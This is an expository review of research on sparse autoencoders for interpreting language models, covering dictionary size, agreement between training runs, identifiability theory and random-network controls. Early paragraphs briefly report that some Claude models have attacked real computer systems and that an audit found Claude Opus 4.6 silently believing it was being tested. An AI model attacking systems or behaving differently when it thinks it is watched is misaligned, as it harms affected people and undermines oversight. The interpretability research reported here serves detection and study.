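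Theory offers little help with choosing a size. In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues measure how many features a layer holds only after fixing the kind of decoder that reads the features, the distribution of the features' values, and the acceptable error. Different choices give different numbers, so there is no single right number of latents, even for a layer whose features are known. For a trained language model, the distribution of feature values is also unknown.

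The laboratories' priorities have also changed. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words, tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, and doing basic research on how models think and generalize. Newer Claude models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and some have attacked real computer systems. Investigators therefore increasingly need to know what a model was representing in a particular case, and a tool can help them find out even if it misses most of the network's features.

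SAEs remain in use for such work. In June 2026 Anthropic published notes on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, and described SAEs as a valuable tool. Some newer methods have no dictionary, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Such a description could name a London borough without a latent for it. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a fluent description may be wrong.

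Other researchers have gone back to neurons, whose number is fixed by the network's design. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the neurons of language models are mostly inactive and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Cammarata, a co-author of the paper, reports in the companion essay that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters.

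In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. If these results hold up, researchers may be able to do much of this work without choosing a dictionary size.

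## Repeated runs and different sizes compared on the same network

Anthropic and OpenAI described one dictionary of each size, so their results do not show whether a second run would have found the same latents. If there is an ideal set of latents to converge on, two runs on the same network should find mostly the same ones, and a larger dictionary should keep most of those a smaller one found.

### Training the same dictionary twice

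An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and used TopK, which keeps the $k$ most active latents. All were trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

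Latents have no natural order, so the researchers first paired them up between SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents by this test. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

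A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so this is a fairly lenient standard. It is still far above chance, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would reach only about 0.15. Most pairs were either clearly similar or largely unrelated.

Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of one SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. For example, one run had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its assigned partner in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. So a single run misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

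Overlap increased with longer training but decreased with more latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale", whereas the conjecture requires convergence. However, the share of matching latents can fall while their number rises. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. On one of these models, 92 per cent of latents (470) matched between two seeds for dictionaries of 512, 87 per cent (3,564) for 4,096 and 54 per cent (17,856) for 32,768.

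The design of the SAE also matters a great deal. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and compared them with other designs. For each latent, they estimated how often a similar one appears in another run. They call a latent stable if this happens in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it happens in at most 5 per cent.

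| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned cutoff for each latent) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 design is the most stable and the least accurate. It is probably stable because the L1 term ranks descriptions that have the same error, whereas a TopK SAE scores them equally. But stability doesn't prove quality, since the L1 optimum at unlimited size is little more than a copy of the data.

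### Stitching a large dictionary into a small one

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, to find out what a larger dictionary adds. They used the stable L1 design. Disagreement between seeds was not their main concern, because 94 per cent of their latents had a match in another SAE of the same size.

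Their method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had, so the reconstruction now includes it twice.

Testing every combination would take far too long, so the researchers compared the latents' directions instead. A latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smallest SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent fires, the smallest SAE's average error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the second-smallest SAE's rises only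 from 2.23 to 2.52.

Adding all the novel latents reduced the smallest SAE's error by almost 10 per cent. The full 1,536-latent SAE has an error 18 per cent lower than the smallest SAE's, so roughly half of the improvement came from new information and the rest from restating existing information in finer detail. To include the restatements, the researchers had to swap whole groups of old latents for new ones, which usually left fewer latents active. They went from 768 latents to 12,288 in steps by alternating between adding and swapping.

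Each increase in dictionary size added new latents, so the smaller dictionary was always incomplete. How many latents count as new rather than restated depends on the cutoff. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, a cutoff of 0.4 worked better than 0.7.

### The "Einstein" latent

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller ones, much as a "red circle" latent would resemble both "red" and "circle". To decompose such latents, Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE instead of on activation vectors. They trained it on the 49,152 latent directions of one GPT-2 SAE and gave it 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction.

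A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into sport, Ireland and words that start with R, among others. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also had directions similar to those of the latents in an ordinary SAE of about the same size, so latents in a large dictionary are partly combinations of latents in a small one.

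Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where "atomic" means that the units have no smaller parts. They conclude that no dictionary size gives canonical units, because small dictionaries are not complete and large ones are not atomic. They advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is strong, but the evidence that latents are not atomic is weaker. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions, and the remainder may contain whatever is specific to Einstein. Structured superposition would also produce shared components. If a network gives physicists similar directions because they have similar effects on the output, a meta-SAE will find a "scientist" component in all of them, whether or not the network represents Einstein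 as a combination of parts. The parts may also depend on the size chosen for the meta-SAE, and a different size might well give different ones.

Another explanation, from Peng and colleagues, is that the dictionaries had too few active latents. In their smallest dictionary, one latent fired on words that start with "a". In a dictionary of 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each included some of the general "a" direction, and no latent covered all words that start with "a". With 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent reappeared alongside the specific ones. The dip at intermediate sizes disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest.

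This result is also relevant to the claim that related features form tight clusters. The median similarity between the latents for these prefixes fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072. If that is typical, clusters are a sign that the dictionary is too small, and the ideal set of features would not have them. But the larger dictionary also had twice as many active latents, so its size may not be the cause of the drop. Embedding models may also differ from the layers inside a language model.

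### What a unique answer would require

Even with a fixed dictionary, the same activation vector can have several sparse descriptions. The usual test is the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that if the spark is greater than $2k$, no vector has two descriptions with $k$ active latents each. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane have a spark of 3, so no vector has two descriptions with one active latent each. But if activities can be negative, $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2$ equals $-\mathbf{d}_3$, so the same vector has one description with two active latents and another with one.

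Computing the spark is NP-hard. A simpler condition, which is sufficient but not necessary, uses the largest overlap $\mu$ between any two directions:

$$(2k-1)\,\mu<1$$

For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.035. The condition can therefore guarantee uniqueness for at most 14 active latents, far fewer than SAEs normally use.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an SAE recovers the true features. They used a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder share the same weights, with no bias or L1 penalty. Suppose feature 1 has its own dimension and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is $(0.5,\,0.2)$ and the best SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2, the strongest, looks weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 is missing. A better algorithm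 could not recover the original strengths from this vector, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same one.

They prove that recovery becomes exact in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input with any active features has only one. The solution is also unique in that limit, but the uniqueness proof assumes that the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, so it does not apply to a dictionary of unlimited size. Language models also appear to be far from the extreme-sparsity limit.

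Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, drop the question of true features and ask only whether two runs agree. In their definition, an SAE is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, two runs always satisfy

$$\|D-D'\Pi^{\top}\|\le\epsilon_D,\qquad \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})-\Pi\,\mathbf{f}'(\mathbf{x})\|\le\epsilon_z$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are the two dictionaries, $\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{f}'$ are the encoders, and $\Pi$ reorders the latents and may flip their signs. Both conditions are necessary, because two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still activate different latents. For example, if a dictionary has four directions in one plane, either of two pairs can reproduce any vector in that plane.

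They prove near-identifiability under four conditions. The reconstruction error must be small on practically every input. Latents must occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together, and their strengths must vary too. Finally, the directions that the data actually use together must be close to perpendicular, in the sense that

$$\Big|\,\|D\mathbf{z}\|^2-\|\mathbf{z}\|^2\,\Big|\;\le\;\delta\,\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$$

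for any activities $\mathbf{z}$ on the latents that two observed inputs use between them. While checking the proof in the proof assistant Lean, the researchers found that their original condition on strengths was too weak, and they replaced it.

They then changed the TopK design to meet these conditions better by allowing negative activations, penalising overlap and giving the encoder several steps. On artificial data with 4,096 features, the average similarity of matched latents rose from 0.61 to 0.999. The comparison exaggerates the gain because the artificial features could be negative. An ordinary TopK SAE needs two latents to represent each such feature, and the one tested had only 4,096 latents.

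On Pythia-160M, the full set of changes lowered the error, but the similarity was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary design. Allowing negative activities without the other changes gave the highest similarity, 0.87. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck at different solutions in different runs. The encoder may still be part of the problem. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a separate search for each input and improved the consistency of dictionaries by 17.6 per cent over the average of six SAE designs.

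Peng and colleagues prove the strongest uniqueness result. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features, that every combination of $K$ features occurs with varied strengths, and that no combination of up to $2K$ directions nearly cancels out. Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that has well-separated directions and reproduces every vector must sometimes use at least $K$ active latents, or at least $2K$ if it is smaller than the true dictionary.

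This resembles the ideal set that Bricken and colleagues had in mind, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Two latents with nearly the same direction almost cancel when one is subtracted from the other, so the theorem's assumptions exclude a dictionary with one latent for each data point, although ordinary training allows one. Real features also do not occur in every combination, since a token that is "Monday" is never "Tuesday". For parent and child features, the researchers prove only that a dictionary recovers when each feature is active, not a unique direction for it.

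### Concepts that a design cannot isolate

Two runs can also agree because both miss the same thing. A ReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector passes a cutoff, so it fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. If a network places three concepts in a row, a latent that fires on the middle one must also fire on at least one of the outer two. Adding more ReLU latents does not change this.

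*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design has a limitation of this sort. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ most active latents, so each latent covers a wedge of activation space. This suits concepts that differ in direction, but not those that differ only in distance from the centre. A fixed $k$ also causes large errors on any concept that needs more than $k$ dimensions.

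The proposed alternative, SpaDE, activates a latent based on the distance between the activation vector and a learned point, and lets the number of active latents vary. On artificial clusters, it isolated a concept that the ReLU and JumpReLU designs missed. It also produced more specific latents on an image model and on a small transformer trained on formal languages.

SpaDE has its own bias toward compact regions, and it covers a curve by cutting it into pieces. Missed concepts can also sometimes be recovered. In the example of three concepts in a row, two ReLU latents together can identify the middle one, because it is the only concept for which one latent fires without the other. Still, these biases are a concrete reason to expect that the design would affect even an unlimited dictionary.

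### How much the disagreement matters

One reply to these findings is that common latents are stable and only rare ones vary. The best evidence for this comes from Peng and colleagues. About 70 per cent of the latents in their dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary up to 131,072. In dictionaries of 16,384 or more, a latent that persisted was more common than one that did not in 80 to 92 per cent of comparisons. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their latents, while PCA directions mostly had no match. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) also reports that a dictionary twice as large kept over 80 per cent of the latents in an early layer and 55 to 65 per cent in deeper ones.

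Peng and colleagues also derive this pattern from their theory. A dictionary of $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, features are ranked from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. In other words, the feature must be common compared with everything the dictionary leaves out. The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls as the square of rank, it covers on the order of $\sqrt m$ features, or about 1,000 for a million latents. If frequency falls more slowly than $1/i$, as Michaud and colleagues found for latents in Gemma Scope, it covers almost nothing until the dictionary is nearly complete. Simulated dictionaries recovered a much larger share.

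In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the network's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents often mention fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Frequency only partly explains which latents are stable. Stable latents fired on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent, not a large gap, and Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that fire often.

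Another reply is that each run samples from one larger set. For this to fit the data, some latents must be nearly certain to appear and others very unlikely. If all latents were equally likely to appear, an overlap of 42 per cent between two runs would mean that each latent had a 58 per cent chance of being absent from any given run. Only about 1 per cent of latents would then be absent from all eight other runs, but Paulo and Belrose observed 35 per cent.

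The latents that rarely reappear would have to come from a large pool. A TopK SAE in the GPT-2 experiment has about 1,600 unstable latents, and if each appears in at most 5 per cent of runs, the pool must contain at least 32,000. The pool may not even be finite. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same subspace, which suggests that each run represents the same subspace with different directions. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but each latent for the other 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. The subspace in GPT-2 is much less confined, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so the evidence that this happens there is weaker.

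The researchers pooled runs by merging latents from many SAEs, keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly training the result. The new dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. *Position* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should prioritize consistency across runs.

The last reply is that a description can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose accept this, as do Leask and colleagues. In the character-counting study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, researchers used ten latents to find a curve that they could then test directly. For such work, it hardly matters whether another run would have divided the curve at different points.

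It matters much more for a list meant to show that no dangerous concept has been left out. If a latent for a rare concept appears in only 5 per cent of runs, a researcher would need about 45 runs for a 90 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

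## Random networks and random dictionaries as controls

Two runs can produce the same latent even if it only reflects the text they share. A more direct test of whether latents reflect what a network has learned is to randomize the network's weights or the dictionary's own directions. If the dictionary looks just as good with either one randomized, its apparent quality is not evidence of learned meaning.

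*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper gives a similar example using BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. A simple classifier trained on the randomised model's activation vectors could still predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

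### Shuffled weights in the one-layer network

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran such a control by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their trained one-layer network and training a dictionary on the shuffled network. This preserved each matrix's values but not their arrangement, so any change in the latents must come from the arrangement that training had produced.

Many of the latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as LaTeX or computer code, and the researchers could not make much sense of them. They concluded that training gives the activation vectors a richer structure than the text alone would.

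The comparison was informal, since the researchers knew which network they were looking at. But the shuffled network produced single-token latents without having learned any narrower features. This suggests a simpler explanation for such latents in the trained network, such as the one for "P", which Bricken and colleagues interpreted as a collapsed group of narrower features.

### Pythia networks with random weights

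In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained network with three random versions. In the first, they redrew every weight at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained matrix. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input and output. The third was the network before its first training step.

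They also included a version of the network that should fail. It kept the trained weights, but each token's embedding was replaced with random noise, generated anew every time the token occurred. Its activation vectors therefore contained no information about the text.

For each version, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active at a time. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones on which the latent fires. The score is the chance that a correctly marked text ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

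In the largest network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to 0.5. In the smallest network, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. This is consistent with the 2023 work, in which auto-interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer networks, according to Heap and colleagues.

The explained variance of the reconstructions followed a similar pattern, with the random versions generally closer to the trained network than to the noise version. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference. The share of loss recovered isn't a useful measure here, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the reconstruction.

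The auto-interpretability score also did not reveal other problems. On the billion-parameter network, the researchers trained SAEs with only 2 latents per dimension and 4 active latents. These SAEs explained clearly less variance than the standard ones but had similar auto-interpretability scores.

### A measure that did separate them

The latents themselves look different from those in a trained network. In a network that had not started training, one latent fires on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical training simulators or running shoes. In a network with redrawn weights and embeddings, another fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". These latents are easy to describe, but they track a string of letters rather than its meaning.

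To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and calculated how its activity is spread over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t q_t\log q_t$$

where $q_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$. This quantity, the entropy, is zero for a latent that fires on only one token and grows as the activity spreads over more of them. In trained networks the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

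Entropy alone does not measure abstraction, since the noise version also had high entropy. Entropy is more useful together with the auto-interpretability score. In random networks, latents that fire on many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained networks had latents that fire on many different tokens and still fit their descriptions. For example, one latent at layer 16 of the largest network, with an auto-interpretability score of 0.957, seems to fire on house numbers in European addresses.

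The entropy measure ignores context. A latent for "the" in abstract algebra and a latent for every "the" both fire on a single token, so both have an entropy of about zero, but only the first requires the network to recognize the subject. A latent with low entropy may therefore still depend on training.

### How random weights preserve or create sparse structure

Suppose that an input vector is a sparse sum of features, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{e}$, where the columns of $D$ are directions, $\mathbf{z}$ holds the strengths and $\mathbf{e}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

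$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}+W\mathbf{e}$$

The strengths $\mathbf{z}$ have not changed, but each feature has a new direction. A dictionary can therefore still find the same sparse structure, provided that $W$ does not bring the directions too close together.

Text is sparse in this sense before any network processes it, since each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. A token's embedding also remains part of the residual stream at later layers. Even a random embedding preserves this sparsity, because it gives a token the same vector each time it occurs.

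A random network can also make its input look sparser. Heap and colleagues generated artificial data in 256 dimensions from 512 features, about five of which were active at a time. They passed this data and structureless Gaussian noise through a small random network with a ReLU. Before the random network, SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than the noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, because the noise had become easier to describe sparsely. The same happened with GloVe vectors, a standard set of word embeddings, and noise with matching statistics.

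One likely reason is that the output of a ReLU layer is already a weighted sum of fixed directions, with many of the weights equal to zero. Dictionary learning fits activations with sums of this form, although in a random layer about half of the weights are nonzero.

Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more. Sparsity created from noise may help explain the good reconstructions, but it has no connection with the text, so it can't explain good descriptions, which must come from the tokens.

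That may make language an unusually easy case. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of networks trained on chess, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A word is rare and meaningful on its own, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork is not necessarily rare, and a network has to work it out from the moves.

### Recovering known features

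The dictionary can also be random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 latents and 20 active.

When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all among the most common. (BatchTopK sets the number of active latents on average over a batch, not for each input.) Ordinary TopK recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

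A rough calculation shows how little 71 per cent means here. Take a vector with no structure at all and 3,200 random directions, and use the 20 directions that give the highest readings. If the squares of their cosine similarities with the vector add up to $A$, the sum of these directions, weighted by their readings and suitably scaled, explains a share of about

$$\frac{A}{1+A}$$

In this case $A$ is about 1.6, so random directions would explain roughly 60 per cent without any training.

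Interference between features also makes the test harder. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference has a typical size of $\sqrt{20/100}$, or about 0.45 of a feature's strength. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, it would be about 0.26. The low recovery rates may therefore not carry over to language models, but they do show that an SAE can reconstruct its data fairly well even when almost all of its directions are wrong.

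### Dictionaries with frozen parts

For real activation vectors, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one part stayed random:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent fires according to a random weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. Training adjusts only the cutoffs and the decoder.

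They compared these with fully trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama 3 8B. They measured explained variance and auto-interpretability, and also ran two tests of usefulness. In single-latent probing, they picked the latent that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified new examples. In causal editing, they tried to change one fact about a word without changing others, such as making the network place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there.

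The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average auto-interpretability score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the trained one. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

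Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline comes close on every measure. The frozen decoder is the best baseline for probing, and the soft-frozen decoder is the best for editing. Across 30 comparisons, with three runs of each SAE, the trained version was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

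The researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions in the table to match the overall spread of the real activation vectors, which helped it reconstruct them. When they instead drew the directions uniformly at random, the decoder explained 43 and 40 per cent of the variance on the two Gemma layers and 27 per cent on Llama, close to the 41, 41 and 30 per cent that the formula above predicts for vectors with no structure. Such a dictionary seems to reconstruct about as much as its size alone would allow. The trained SAEs explained 81 to 89 per cent, so they had clearly learned something about how real activation vectors are arranged.

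The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by 37 degrees:

$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{start}}+0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ can be any unit vector perpendicular to the latent's starting direction. If training aligns $\mathbf{u}$ with a real feature, the latent's similarity with that feature is 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any of the random starting directions. That is correct, but a latent can represent a feature quite well without matching its direction exactly. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduced the editing score only to 0.68, and a latent can still reach a similarity of 0.31 under that limit. The soft-frozen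 results are therefore weak evidence that random directions are good enough.

Some of the tests are also not sensitive enough to separate good dictionaries from bad ones. On Llama, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and scored 0.50 on probing, no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A stronger conclusion would be hard to justify, because explained variance consistently distinguished trained SAEs from the random controls.

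### A geometry of concepts that random categories share

Claims about how concepts are arranged also need controls. In an earlier study of how Gemma-2B represents hierarchies, Park and colleagues reported that the direction for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and that sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. They first whitened the network's output vectors, one for each token, by shifting and rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions.

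In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same analysis on cases where the pattern should be absent. "Joy" and "sadness" were at right angles, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with unrelated objects showed the same right angles and simplices, as did animal categories in an untrained output matrix. They call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

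A worked example in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* explains why. Suppose that there are only six tokens, a to f, and that whitening has put their vectors at right angles with length one. Invent a category called "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and let its vector be their average:

$$\mathbf{v}=\tfrac13(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}),\qquad \mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{v})=\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0$$

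The difference between the member a and its category is perpendicular to the category, even though the category is meaningless. (The original example adds the vectors instead of averaging them, but the identity holds only for the average.) A real network has more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular to each other. But in 2,048 dimensions, random directions are close to perpendicular anyway.

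Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that the right angles disappear when they pair concepts with the wrong parents. Invented categories would pass the same test, so this result does not defend the original claim. In the six-token example, pairing d with "blegg" gives a cosine of −0.5 instead of 0. The test shows that the parent's vector is built partly from the child's tokens, which is true of any nested categories.

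Their other result is better evidence that the model learned something. They assumed that words closer together in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, appear together more often. They derived from this that the main directions of variation should first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. On many trees of 15 words, Gemma's output vectors matched this prediction much better than after the researchers shuffled the words.

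Training therefore gives Gemma a hierarchical geometry that a random arrangement lacks. But the prediction uses only word statistics, much as word counts alone produce the circle of months. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry need not come from any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

### What each control rules out

| Control | What stays the same | What a clearly better result rules out |
|---|---|---|
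| Shuffled weights (Bricken and colleagues) | Text, network design, values of the weights | Text and design alone produce the latents |
| Random weights with trained embeddings (Heap and colleagues) | Text, network design, embeddings | The structure is already in the embeddings |
| New noise for every token (Heap and colleagues) | Trained weights | The score needs no information about the text |
| Frozen decoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | Network, text, trainable encoder | Any large set of directions works as well |
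| Soft-frozen decoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | The same, with limited movement of the directions | Moderate changes to random directions are enough |
| Frozen encoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | Network, text, trainable cutoffs and decoder | Latents can fire by random rules |
| Invented categories and untrained output vectors (Golechha and colleagues) | Whitening and the recipe for concept vectors | The analysis creates the geometry |
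| Shuffled words (Nava and Wyart) | Trained output vectors and the shape of the tree | Any words would fit the tree |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests further controls, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained one. These can take little compute, because a result that beats just 20 random versions has a p-value of 1/21, just below 0.05. The paper also calls beating random controls a low bar. Several incompatible explanations may beat them all, as might dictionaries trained from different seeds, and the controls can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

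### Which claims about learned meaning survive

A high average auto-interpretability score alone is no longer good evidence that a dictionary has found learned features. The average does not distinguish a latent for the string "Stark" from one for house numbers, because both are easy to describe. The entropy results from Heap and colleagues suggest that SAEs do find more in trained networks than in random ones, and they do not claim otherwise. A more informative measure would be the number of latents that fire on varied tokens and still fit their descriptions, reported next to the same count for a random network.

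None of the controls in the table tests whether the network uses a latent. Bricken and colleagues reply that a latent's effects on the output do test this, because dictionary learning doesn't use them. They gave a language model descriptions of latents and neurons based only on when they fire, and asked it which tokens each one makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a random network, the weights between the layer and the output are random too, so a latent for "trainers" should raise the scores of arbitrary tokens. Running the same test on the shuffled network would check this.

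The causal-editing results weaken this reply only slightly. That test trains a mask that can transfer many latents at once, and many random directions can add up to a useful one, so the test is weak evidence about any single latent. The effect of removing the Arabic-script latent alone is much stronger evidence.

The evidence therefore supports the claims that training creates structure a random network lacks, and that individual latents with specific, predictable effects have learned meanings. It doesn't show that every latent in a dictionary reflects learning, because an unlimited dictionary for a random network would also contain interpretable latents, including many for single tokens. Some of the latents in a trained network's dictionary would be there even if the network had learned nothing.
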